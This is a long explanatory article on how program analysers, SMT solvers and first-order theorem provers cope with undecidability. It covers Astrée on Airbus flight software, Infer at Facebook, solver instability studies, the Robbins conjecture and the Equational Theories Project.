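But for some true claims, no k is large enough. One is the earlier claim that x never equals 7 if it starts at 0 and keeps rising by 2, with whole numbers of any size. The solver must rule out sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, and a larger k only makes these sequences start further back, at −1 or −3. Adding the invariant "x is even" excludes all of them. According to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), claims about software often have this problem, so tools commonly add invariants from elsewhere. Abstract interpretation can supply some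 of these invariants, although intervals cannot express "even".

### Refining an abstraction

A tool can also start with a very coarse description of the program and add detail only where it is needed to rule out a false alarm. This is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Suppose x and y both start at 0, each round of a loop adds 1 to both, and we want to prove that x always equals y.

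1. At first the tool tracks no facts about x and y, so it finds a possible error before the first round.
2. A solver checks that particular path. It would need x = 0, y = 0 and x ≠ y, which is impossible, so the alarm is false. If the solver had found values, the tool would have reported a real error.
3. The tool extracts a fact that rules out the path, such as x = y, and starts again with this fact added to its description.
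4. The fact holds at the start and every round preserves it, so the tool reports that the claim is true.

Step 3 depends on choosing the facts well. The facts x = 0 and y = 0 also rule out the first path, but the tool then finds a false alarm after one round. If it rules that out with x = 1 and y = 1, the next false alarm comes after two rounds, and this can go on forever. Blanchet and colleagues said one reason they didn't use the method on flight software was that it might never finish. They also thought a tool was unlikely to discover the more complicated facts they needed.

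CPAchecker, the tool that Baier and colleagues describe, offers all three methods. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and by default it stops the search after 900 seconds.

### Astrée and flight-control software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée, an abstract interpreter, in 2001. It is designed for control programs that read sensors, compute outputs, wait for the next clock tick and repeat. These programs use no recursion and do not request new memory while they run.

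Blanchet and colleagues refined Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that Astrée's alarms were false and look for the causes. They reduced false alarms on their main program, which had 132,000 lines, from 1,200 to 11.

Many alarms came from counters that seemed able to overflow. These counters rise by at most 1 per clock tick, and flight time is limited, so the researchers made Astrée track how each variable relates to the clock. Other alarms came from digital filters, which smooth a signal by computing each value from the previous two. For example, a filter might multiply the last value by 1.5 and subtract 0.7 times the one before. If both values lie in [−1, 1], the interval computed for the next value is [−2.2, 2.2], and it keeps growing on later rounds. The real values stay bounded because each pair of consecutive values remains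 inside an ellipse, so the researchers added ellipses to the ways Astrée can describe possible values.

In November 2003 the code analyser Astrée took 1 hour 20 minutes to prove that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, and it raised no false alarms. IEEE CSS (2019) reports the same result for the A380's control code, where the analysis took 14 hours.

Airbus engineers could also do the final tuning themselves. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe analysing a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run gave 467 alarms, and adjusting general settings left 327. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differ, but Astrée had lost the connection between their positions. The engineers inserted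 a hint for Astrée to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms. One of these was a real error, in which an addition gave 3,090,427,953. This is too large for the variable that stored it, and the C standard does not specify what happens then. The engineers eventually removed all the false alarms.

These false alarms had ordinary causes, and people removed them by supplying the missing relation. Blanchet and colleagues note that for any finite set of programs, some description exists that gives no false alarms. The difficulty is finding it, as with a table of answers to ten halting questions, and the work may not carry over to other software. *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR, covers AstréeA, a version for programs whose tasks run concurrently. After four years of work, AstréeA could analyse all 1.6 million lines of an Airbus program, but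 with many alarms.

### Infer and the bugs that engineers fix

Facebook, now Meta, uses its analyser Infer to find bugs in apps that change thousands of times a day. Infer summarises what each procedure needs and what it can return, and uses the summary wherever other code calls the procedure, so after a change it has to re-analyse only part of the program. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found a procedure that could return an empty pointer that came from several calls deeper, and the calling code used the pointer without checking it. The team reported this and 14 other bugs to OpenSSL's developers, who fixed them all.

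*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, a 2019 article by the company's analysis team, judges the tools mainly by how many of their reports developers act on. One tool, Infer, at first ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to developers, who fixed almost none. When Infer instead commented on new code during review, developers fixed over 70%. The analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed, so the fix rate depends heavily on when a report arrives and is a poor measure of accuracy. Between 2014 and the article's publication, developers fixed more than 100,000 reported issues.

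The team also set out to prove that Android code had no data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Engineers needed help before the proof tool would be ready, so the team gave up on a proof and built a detector that aims to report mostly real races. In the year to March 2018, developers fixed over 2,500 races that it reported. The team knew of only three Android races that the detector missed that year, all because of bugs in the detector, but it may have missed others that nobody noticed.

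Companies differ in how many false alarms they accept. At Google, developers routinely ignored or switched off analysers with more than about 10% false alarms, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found a rate above 90% at the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose tools favour catching every possible bug. Each false alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. Companies also use bounded model checking. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of one such tool, reports its use at the defence company Lockheed Martin and in a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA. Cordeiro leads the tool's development.

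### What each design gives up

École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation* observes that unsound tools, and tools that may never stop, are easy to build, while tools that are sound and always stop are much harder. Each design escapes Rice's theorem by giving up a different guarantee:

| Design | An error report means | "No error" means | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation (Astrée) | A possible error | No run has an error | Freedom from false alarms |
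| Bounded model checking | A real error | No error within the bound | Longer runs |
| k-induction, abstraction refinement | A real error | No run has an error | A definite answer every time |
| Infer | A likely error | No likely error found | Certainty in both directions |

Astrée would need coarse descriptions even if the halting problem were decidable. The undecidability theorem does not strictly apply to the Airbus programs, because they have a fixed amount of memory. But the main program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed had over 21,000 variables, which gave it far too many states for a tool to examine each one.

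## How do SMT solvers work in undecidable theories?

Bounded model checking, k-induction and abstraction refinement all use an SMT solver to check individual formulas. Many of these formulas belong to decidable classes, but program verifiers also produce formulas from undecidable classes, on which the solver may return "unknown" or run until its time limit. For both kinds of formula, the solver builds on a method for SAT, a simpler, decidable problem.

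### SAT and clause learning

A SAT formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the formula true. With n variables there are 2^n choices, so a program can decide the problem by trying them all. But SAT is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. SAT solvers still handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, mostly through a method called conflict-driven clause learning.

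The solver first rewrites the formula as a list of clauses, each of which offers several alternatives and needs at least one of them to hold. Suppose the list contains these two:

- p is false, or a is false, or b is true.
- a is false, or b is false.

The solver guesses that p is true, then q, r and s, and then a. The first clause then forces b to be true, and the second forces it to be false. The solver traces this conflict back to p and a, and adds a new clause, "p is false or a is false". Since q, r and s played no part in the conflict, the new clause stops p and a from both being true under any of the eight combinations of q, r and s. In a large formula, one learned clause can exclude billions of combinations. The search ends when every variable has a value and no clause fails, or when the solver learns a clause with no alternatives left, which proves that the formula has no solution.

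### Adding other theories

An SMT solver connects a SAT solver to separate solvers for particular theories, such as arithmetic. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate this with a formula that requires x < 0, y < 0, and either x + y > 0 or x·y < 0. Microsoft's solver Z3 can handle it as follows:

1. The SAT solver treats each of the four inequalities as a true-or-false variable and ignores what it means. The first two have to be true.
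2. The SAT solver guesses that x + y > 0 is true. The arithmetic solver reports that this contradicts x < 0 and y < 0, so the SAT solver learns a clause against the combination.
3. Now x·y < 0 has to be true. The arithmetic solver reports another contradiction, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.
4. There is nothing left to try, so the formula has no solution.

Another component tracks equalities. If a = b, it derives f(a) = f(b), even if the formula specifies nothing else about the function f.

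*Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) shows the components working together on a query from Verus, which verifies Rust programs. The Rust program goes through a list and maintains a number, ub, that should be at least as large as every element so far. Verus has to prove that each round preserves this loop invariant. It queries the solver for a counterexample, meaning a round i after which the element at some position j ≤ i is larger than the new ub.

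The SAT solver splits the search into two cases. If j is less than i, the solver applies the invariant to position j and derives that the element there is at most the old ub, which is never larger than the new one. Otherwise, j is a whole number that is at least i and less than i + 1, so the arithmetic solver derives j = i. The equality component then derives that the elements at j and i are the same, and the program has just ensured that ub is at least the element at i. Both cases end in a contradiction, so there is no counterexample. The real query has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds general facts about lists and other data.

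### Which theories are decidable?

The table below lists some common theories. "Linear" means that a formula may add variables and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. An unspecified function is one like f above.

| Formulas about | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| True-or-false variables | Yes |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits | Yes |
| Linear arithmetic on integers | Yes |
| Real numbers with multiplication | Yes, but very slow in the worst case |
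| Unspecified functions, without "for all" | Yes |
| Integers with multiplication | No |
| Unspecified functions, with "for all" | No |

The undecidability of integer arithmetic with multiplication follows from Yuri Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem about integer equations. Linear integer arithmetic stays decidable with quantifiers (phrases such as "for all x" and "there is an x"), but becomes undecidable when unspecified functions are also added.

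Program verifiers need both of the features that cause undecidability, quantifiers and multiplication of integers of any size. The invariant in the Verus example uses a quantifier to cover all earlier positions, and F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes Z3 formulas with both, according to its documentation.

### Quantifiers and pattern matching

To use a statement about all x, a solver replaces x with particular expressions, which is called instantiation. There are infinitely many possible expressions, so solvers usually choose them by E-matching. The statement comes with a pattern, and the solver instantiates it only when it finds an expression that fits the pattern.

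An example in Microsoft's guide to Z3 shows how much depends on the pattern. A formula requires that f(g(x)) = x for all x, that g(a) = g(b), and that a ≠ b. These requirements are contradictory, because if g(a) = g(b), then f(g(a)) = f(g(b)), and so a = b.

With the pattern g(x), the solver instantiates the statement with x = a and x = b, because g(a) and g(b) both occur in the formula. This gives f(g(a)) = a and f(g(b)) = b, and the equality component then finds the contradiction. With the pattern f(g(x)), the solver finds nothing to match, because f doesn't occur outside the quantified statement. It never instantiates the statement and returns "unknown". The formula is the same in both cases and has a two-line refutation, so undecidability doesn't explain this failure.

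The "E" in E-matching stands for equality, because the solver also matches expressions that fit the pattern only after a term is replaced with an equal one. If the formula contains f(a) and also requires a = g(b), then f(a) fits the pattern f(g(x)) with x = b.

A pattern that matches too easily can cause a matching loop, in which each new fact leads to another forever. Suppose a verifier has the rule "if type x is a subtype of type y, then arrays of x are a subtype of arrays of y", and the pattern is "x is a subtype of y". A single fact about integers and real numbers then produces a fact about arrays of them, which fits the pattern again and produces a fact about arrays of arrays, and so on. Solvers use heuristics to break such loops, and verifier developers try to avoid them by choosing narrower patterns. But narrow patterns can make a verifier report errors in correct programs (Bugariu,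 Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller, 2023, *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers*).

### Instantiating from a candidate model

Model-based instantiation needs no patterns. The solver first ignores the quantified statement and finds values for everything else. It then looks for an x that violates the statement under those values, and adds the instance for that x. On the formula above, this could go as follows:

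1. The solver chooses a = 0 and b = 1, and lets g always return 2 and f always return 0.
2. The statement f(g(x)) = x fails for x = 1, which is the value of b. The solver adds f(g(b)) = b.
3. The solver changes f so that it always returns 1. Now the statement fails for x = 0, the value of a, so the solver adds f(g(a)) = a.
4. The formula without the quantified statement is now contradictory, so there is no solution.

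If the solver finds no x that violates the statement, it has a solution. For example, one of Microsoft's formulas requires a > 0, f(a, b) < a, and f(x, x) ≥ x + a for all x. A solver could answer with a = 1, b = 2, f(1, 2) = 0, and f(x, y) = x + 1 for all other inputs. E-matching cannot confirm such a solution, because running out of matches doesn't show that the statement holds for every x.

For several restricted kinds of formula, model-based instantiation always finishes with the right answer. One kind allows statements about all x but no functions that produce new objects, so the solver need only consider the finitely many objects that the formula names. On other kinds of formula, it may never stop. Z3 will probably run forever if a formula has only infinite solutions, such as a formula describing an ordering in which every object has a larger one.

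Program verifiers usually switch model-based instantiation off, and Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built for verification, leaves it out. Sundance has about 13,600 lines of code, compared with about 519,000 for Z3. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, it solved 90.2% of 4,086 Verus queries that its developers had not used while building it. All of these queries came from projects already verified with Z3, so Z3's near-perfect score on them was guaranteed. Sundance's result suggests that most queries from finished projects need only the simple methods.

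### Multiplying unknown integers

When a formula multiplies unknown integers, a solver could find any solution that exists by trying all values in order. Bit-blasting is a faster way to search for small solutions. The solver gives each variable a fixed number of bits, writes out long multiplication as a formula about the individual bits, and passes that formula to a SAT solver. If no solution fits in that many bits, it can allow more and try again. The SAT solver does most of the computation, so a faster one speeds up the search. Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) connected the SMT solver Bitwuzla to a SAT solver that runs on many machines, and they note that the best SAT solvers of this kind solve some hard problems hundreds of times faster than ordinary ones.

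*Incomplete SMT Techniques for Solving Non-Linear Formulas over the Integers* (2020) describes another use of temporary bounds. If x can only be 1, 2 or 3, then x·y is y, 2y or 3y, so the solver can split the problem into linear cases. If it finds no solution, it enlarges the range. This can soon produce too many cases to handle, so the solver can instead move to a new range and drop the old one.

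To prove that there is no solution of any size, a solver can use incremental linearisation, which replaces each product with a new variable and adds facts about multiplication only as it needs them. Take the condition x·y > 10, where x is 1 or 2 and y is 1, 2 or 3:

1. The solver replaces x·y with p. All the conditions are now linear, including p > 10.
2. The linear solver returns a candidate, such as x = 2, y = 3 and p = 11.
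3. The candidate is wrong, because 2 · 3 = 6.
4. The solver adds a lemma that excludes it. Since x ≤ 2 and y is positive, x·y ≤ 2y, so p ≤ 2y.
5. Since y ≤ 3, the lemma makes p at most 6, which contradicts p > 10. The original condition therefore has no solution.

Here the solver could also have tried all six combinations. *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota, 2026) gives an example in which x has no upper limit, with the conditions x² ≤ x and x ≥ 2. The solver replaces x² with p and gets the wrong candidate x = 2, p = 1. It then adds the lemma that p ≥ 2x whenever x ≥ 2. Together with p ≤ x, this gives 2x ≤ x, which is impossible for a positive x, so this one lemma rules out infinitely many values.

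The lemmas come from a fixed list of templates, and the choice of templates greatly affects which problems a solver can settle. Dančo and colleagues added templates for powers such as x³. Their solver found that (−19)³ + 35³ + (−33)³ = 79 in about 20 seconds, while Z3 and three other solvers failed to find any three cubes with this sum in three minutes. On a set of 1,100 number-theory problems, many of them about sums of cubes, the best general version of the new solver settled 586 and Z3 settled 118. So at least 468 of Z3's failures were on problems that a different method could solve in three minutes.

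Across all 25,444 problems in the test collection, however, Z3 solved far more, 19,205 against 14,086. Many of these problems have hundreds of products but small solutions, which bit-blasting finds more directly. Problems of this kind are semi-decidable, so undecidability could explain Z3's failures only on problems that have no solution.

### Proofs that break after harmless changes

Because solvers depend on heuristics for guessing and instantiating, a change that makes no logical difference can make a solver time out on a problem it had solved quickly. Even renaming a variable can break a proof. Researchers call this instability.

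Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured instability on 17,043 queries from six verification projects. They varied each query by shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols, or giving the solver a different random seed. They made 60 variants of each kind and ran Z3 on each for up to 60 seconds. Roughly, they counted a query as unstable if Z3 solved between 5% and 95% of its variants, or if the three kinds of change led to different verdicts.

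With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The highest share was 5.0%, in a version of the security program Komodo written in the verification language Dafny. Another version of Komodo kept to a decidable logic and had only 0.5%, but it also had fewer features. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds made little difference in the two projects with reported results. These were finished projects whose developers had already dealt with the worst cases, so instability is probably more common during development.

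Upgrading the solver could also break proofs. Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. The researchers traced 115 of these to a single edit that added eight lines and deleted two, and another 77 to a similarly small one. Both edits affected the order in which Z3 stored alternatives joined by "or". Z3's developers have since changed the code.

*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) found the same instability outside program verifiers. It tested 60,000 variants of queries from bounded model checking, other program analysis and a solver competition, changing only the order of statements. Z3 was unstable on 29% of the bounded model checking queries on which it or its rival cvc5 had timed out, compared with 8% of randomly chosen ones. Some queries took almost 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time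 in another.

### What causes instability?

One cause of instability is the large number of irrelevant facts in a typical query. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) identified the statements that Z3 used in its proofs and found that 96% to 99% of a typical query was unnecessary. Removing the unnecessary statements made 78% of the unstable queries stable.

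That experiment needed a successful proof to start from. The researchers also built a filter called Shake that doesn't need one. It starts with the symbols in the claim to be proved, selects the facts that mention them, then the facts that mention any symbols in those, and so on. Facts that it reaches late or never are probably irrelevant, and removing them reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5.

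The same paper presents instability as a consequence of undecidability, since a solver that cannot prove every true claim may succeed on one version of a query and fail on another. Cebeci and colleagues suspect instead that most instability comes from fixable engineering problems. They examined 11 unstable queries in detail and found such a problem in every one. Bugs in Z3 caused six, unsuitable settings caused two, and patterns that didn't work as intended caused three. Three corrections to Z3 fixed the six caused by bugs.

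The sample of eleven queries is small and unsystematic, so it cannot show how common these causes are. But one query shows that instability doesn't require undecidability. It had only four 32-bit variables and no quantifiers, so it belonged to a decidable class, yet Z3's running time varied greatly with a constant in a condition that should have made no difference. With a different setting, Z3 solved it instantly every time.

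### What users do about it

Users of Dafny, Verus and F* can often stabilise a proof by changing which facts the solver is given. If the solver returns "unknown" quickly, it may lack a fact, and the programmer can add an intermediate claim that leads it to the right instantiation. If it times out, it may be exploring irrelevant facts, and the programmer can hide the definitions of functions that the proof doesn't need. Dafny has the keyword "opaque" for this, and Verus has "hide".

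The developers of vWasm, a compiler verified in F*, went further by switching off Z3's solver for nonlinear arithmetic, limiting how far Z3 could unfold recursive functions, using few quantifiers and choosing many patterns by hand. Almost none of their 1,755 queries were unstable in the Mariposa study, but so much manual work is impractical for most projects. Newer verifiers may need less of it. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, a 2025 paper on Verus, reports that all 363 queries in one project and 99% of the 1,472 in another were stable.

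It can be hard to guess which definition to hide. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an unstable Verus proof in a file that imported 27 other packages. An unrelated function in one of those packages caused the instability. The paper's tool finds such causes by comparing a variant of the query that succeeds with one that fails, and looking for quantified statements that the solver instantiated too often or too rarely in the failed run. It then removes a statement or adds particular instances of it, and tests whether the query has become stable. The tool repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries, and 87% of the repairs involved only one quantified statement.

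Rewriting every query into a standard form before solving it has worked less well. The same paper cites an attempt that reduced instability by 20% in one project but increased it by 76% in another. Shah, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (2025) that the annual solver competition also test stability. However, the rules by Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) list five tracks, none of them for stability.

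### A billion queries a day

Amazon Web Services runs SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day, according to *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* (Whalen, 2023). Some queries concern code and hardware and are at the limit of what solvers can do. Others check customers' security settings while the customers wait.

Amazon's tool Zelkova performs many of these checks. It translates the rules about who may access a customer's data into a formula, then checks properties such as whether the rules allow public access. One test for "public" is whether the rules admit more than a certain number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). Counting addresses is difficult to express in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

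Zelkova's formulas concern text with wildcards, numbers with a fixed number of bits, and comparisons of integers. Such formulas are decidable, but every known algorithm for deciding them can take exponential time. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers on the same query and uses the first answer. If none finishes in time, it treats the data as public, and Amazon may then block access to it. This is the safer assumption, but if an upgrade made a solver slower, customers could be locked out of their own data. When Amazon's engineers tested cvc5 as a replacement for its predecessor, CVC4, cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not solve in 30 seconds but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. The engineers kept CVC4 and added cvc5.

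## How do theorem provers settle open conjectures?

Automated theorem provers such as Vampire and E handle "for all" statements more systematically than SMT solvers do. If a conjecture follows from the given axioms, the provers' basic method will eventually find a proof, though the search may take too long to be practical.

These provers work in first-order logic, whose statements combine "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is" with unspecified functions and relations. A statement is valid if it is true whatever the objects, functions and relations are. For example, "if f(g(x)) = x for all x, and g(a) = g(b), then a = b" is valid. A conjecture follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when "if the axioms hold, then the conjecture holds" is valid, so an algorithm that decided validity could settle a wide range of mathematical questions.

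In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of first-order logic is valid. For each of his machines, Turing constructed a formula that is valid exactly when the machine eventually prints a given symbol. An algorithm that decided validity could therefore decide whether a machine ever prints that symbol, which no algorithm can do.

Validity is still semi-decidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid statement has a finite proof from a fixed set of rules. A proof is a string of characters, so a program can test every string in order of length to see whether it proves the statement. The program eventually finds a proof if the statement is valid and runs forever if it isn't. This search is hopeless in practice, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. A usable prover has to derive consequences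 from the axioms instead of testing every string.

### Resolution and superposition

Most provers add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derive consequences until two of them contradict each other, which proves the conjecture. One rule they use, called resolution, derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If the statements contain variables, the prover first looks for values that make the two copies of A identical, which is called unification. For example, with n = 12, "n is not divisible by 4, or n is even" and "12 is divisible by 4" give "12 is even".

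Superposition extends this to equations by replacing equals with equals. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof that Vampire found about an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into a third. The only axiom is that a ◇ ((b ◇ c) ◇ (a ◇ d)) = d for all a, b, c and d. The conjecture is that a ◇ (b ◇ (a ◇ d)) = d for all a, b and d.

1. Vampire assumes that the conjecture is false, so there are particular elements p, q and r with p ◇ (q ◇ (p ◇ r)) ≠ r.
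2. It combines the axiom with itself. The axiom shows that every element z is a product, because z = u ◇ ((v ◇ w) ◇ (u ◇ z)). The part b ◇ c can therefore be any element z, which gives a ◇ (z ◇ (a ◇ d)) = d for all a, z and d.
3. This equation turns the left side of the assumption into r, so r ≠ r. That is a contradiction, and the conjecture is proved.

A prover that applied equations freely in both directions could replace d with a ◇ (z ◇ (a ◇ d)) over and over. Provers avoid this with a term ordering, a well-founded order on expressions similar to the orders used in termination proofs. They use an equation only to replace a larger expression with a smaller one. Some equations, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, have no fixed direction, so the prover applies them only where the result is smaller. Knuth–Bendix completion, an older method for equations, works similarly.

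Provers also delete redundant statements. After step 2, Vampire no longer needs the original axiom, because it is the special case of the new equation with z = b ◇ c. Without such deletions, the prover would derive further consequences from both.

Neither restriction prevents the prover from finding a proof when one exists. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes superposition as a complete method for first-order logic. The prover must only avoid postponing any statement forever. But completeness puts no useful limit on the running time, so users often give it up for speed. Prover9, for instance, can discard every statement above a chosen length, even though the proof may need one of them.

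The best settings vary from problem to problem. Bolan and colleagues report that Prover9 took several hours to prove one lemma with settings that allowed a large search, and 0.2 seconds with better ones. Vampire's standard mode therefore runs a schedule of different strategies, each with its own time limit. Giving Vampire less time can produce a proof sooner, because it then spends less time on strategies that don't work. Running several provers also helps. In a 2024 comparison on about 770 problems that Vampire or Prover9 could solve, each prover solved about 20% of them that the other did not.

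### The Robbins conjecture

In 1933 Edward Huntington published three axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" (written +) and "not" (written n). Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

    n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies this equation. The conjecture was that the equation and the two axioms about sums together imply all the other laws of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove it, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it.

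McCune (1996) describes the history of the proof in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*. Steve Winker learned of the problem in 1979, and Larry Wos suggested looking for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Provers at Argonne National Laboratory easily showed that some conditions, such as n(n(x)) = x, were sufficient. In the early 1980s, Winker used ideas from prover searches to prove by hand that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that there are two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). The only remaining step was to show that such a pair always exists.

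Nobody made significant progress for more than a decade. McCune's new prover, EQP, started from Robbins's equation and the assumption that n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y. On 10 October 1996, after searching for about eight days and using about 30 megabytes of memory, it derived a contradiction.

EQP differed from Otter, McCune's earlier prover, mainly in how it treated sums. There are 30,240 ways to order and bracket a sum of six different terms, and a prover that treats the two axioms about sums like any others can derive many of these versions separately. EQP built the two axioms into unification, so it treated all versions as the same sum. It was also restricted to equations and offered more strategies for combining them.

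EQP could not yet write out its proof in a form that a simple program could check. McCune therefore used the proof to guide Otter, which proved the same theorem with the ordinary axioms about sums, and a small checking program confirmed the result. Otter's rules were thus strong enough for this theorem, but it had lacked a way to find the proof among all the other consequences. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, every proof known by 2000 was based on EQP's.

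### When the conjecture is false

A prover that looks only for proofs may run forever on a false conjecture. A finite model finder instead looks for a counterexample with a fixed number of elements, first two, then three and so on. For each size, it can encode the search for a multiplication table as a SAT problem, with a true-or-false variable for every possible value of every cell. Two elements are enough to show that x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). Let 1 ◇ 1 = 0 and let all other products be 1. The operation is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1.

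The number of tables grows from 16 for two elements to about 3 × 10^17 for five. In *Case Study*, Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) put the practical limit of these programs at around 20 elements. Extra facts can make a search much faster. Bolan and colleagues describe a false implication whose smallest counterexample has 15 elements. Given only the law and the negated conclusion, the model finder Mace4 had not finished checking size 11 after seven hours. When they added the fact that squares can be cancelled on the left, it finished in under five minutes. With one more consequence of the law, it took less than a second.

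Some false conjectures have no finite counterexample. One is the conjecture that the law y ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ y))) = x implies (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ x)) = x. The implication holds in every finite structure. By the law, multiplying by y on the left can produce any element x. In a finite structure, multiplying two different elements by y on the left must then give different products, so y can be cancelled. Putting y ◇ y for x in the law gives y ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ y))) = y ◇ y, and cancelling the first y on both sides leaves the conclusion, with y in place of x.

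In an infinite structure, the cancellation can fail. A prover can show this through saturation, meaning it runs out of new consequences without reaching a contradiction. Because the method is complete, the conjecture then cannot follow from the law. In this example the prover can derive nothing, since the law cannot be combined with itself or applied to the negated conclusion.

Janota and colleagues show how to turn a saturated set of equations into an explicit counterexample. The counterexample's elements are the expressions that the equations cannot simplify. Multiplying two elements means joining them with ◇ and simplifying the result. In the example, a and (a ◇ a) ◇ (a ◇ (a ◇ a)) are different expressions and neither can be simplified, so the conclusion fails for a.

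Many searches never saturate, however, and no combination of methods can refute every false conjecture. If one could, running it alongside a search for proofs would decide validity, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

### 22 million implications

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which tested provers on a complete class of small questions about magmas. A magma is a set with a single operation ◇ and no other requirements. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use ◇ at most four times, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. For every pair of laws, the participants wanted to know whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, which gave them 22,028,942 possible implications to settle.

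Implication between equations is undecidable in general, but the participants settled all of these cases by 14 April 2025, with every answer checked in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true. Many of these follow from others by chaining implications together or by reversing the order of every product, so only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automatic provers could find all of those proofs.

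In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) later ran Vampire on every pair separately, without these shortcuts. The last round had a time limit of ten minutes per pair.

| | Implications | Settled by Vampire |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8,173,585 | 8,173,585 |
| False | 13,855,357 | 13,854,295 |

Vampire failed only on 1,062 false implications, of which 310 need an infinite counterexample. For the other 752, a program that tried tables of every size would eventually find a counterexample, so the obstacle was the size of the search. Janota and colleagues also found 304 false implications that Vampire could refute only by saturation, and at least 196 of them have no finite counterexample. Separate checking programs confirmed 261 of the 304 infinite counterexamples.

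An automatic proof can be correct and still explain little. Tao found one of the project's proofs unintelligible and challenged others to replace it. Twee, a prover that specialises in equations, produced a 137-step version. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) presents a tool that breaks such proofs into lemmas, runs several provers on each one, and combines the results into a shorter proof.

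### Counterexamples that people had to construct

The participants refuted most false implications with small tables or with linear magmas, in which x ◇ y = ax + by for fixed a and b. About two dozen needed special constructions. The hardest case was showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took several months to prove and formalise. The final proof has over 4,000 lines of Lean.

One of the most useful methods was the greedy construction, which fills in an infinite multiplication table one product at a time. A missing product usually becomes a new element, and the law then forces some other entries. The mathematician has to find rules that prevent these entries from contradicting each other. Since the construction keeps adding elements, it never produces a finite magma.

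Provers helped people choose which properties to give a counterexample. For example, a counterexample might have an element that leaves everything unchanged when multiplied by it. Assuming this property makes the construction easier, but it might also make the conclusion true, in which case no counterexample could have it. So the participants had a prover try to derive the conclusion from the law and the extra property. If it found no proof after perhaps 20 minutes, they considered the property a promising assumption. They used this approach to find an infinite magma that satisfies law 1323 but not law 2744.

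Other classes of laws need less human help. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) studies laws for quasigroups, structures in which one can always divide on both sides. A program could find a finite counterexample to every false implication between these laws, although finding the larger counterexamples required well-chosen assumptions.

### An open case closed in eight seconds

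Participants also examined laws with five operations. For some of these, they knew that every finite magma satisfying the law has only one element, but not whether a larger, infinite magma satisfies it. One was law 12857:

    x = y ◇ ((x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ z))) ◇ y)

*ALPS* (2026) reports that Vampire settled this case. Given the law and the assumption that two elements differ, Vampire saturated after 7.95 seconds with 357 equations and no contradiction. Some magma with at least two elements therefore satisfies the law, and it must be infinite. Twee confirmed the answer with a different search. The result also settles law 33436, the same law with every product reversed.

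Many similar cases were harder. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) counts 96 laws in a fixed version of the project's records that were satisfied by no finite magma with more than one element and by no known infinite magma. It adds 28 classifications by describing infinite magmas with finite sets of rules. Each set of rules defines the whole magma exactly, so a proof can show that the law holds everywhere in it.

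### The last finite case

The participants also wanted to know which implications hold in all finite magmas. Another 820 hold there but not in all magmas, usually because cancellation becomes possible, as in the earlier example. By December 2025 they had settled every case except whether law 677 implies law 255 in every finite magma, and the mirror image of that question.

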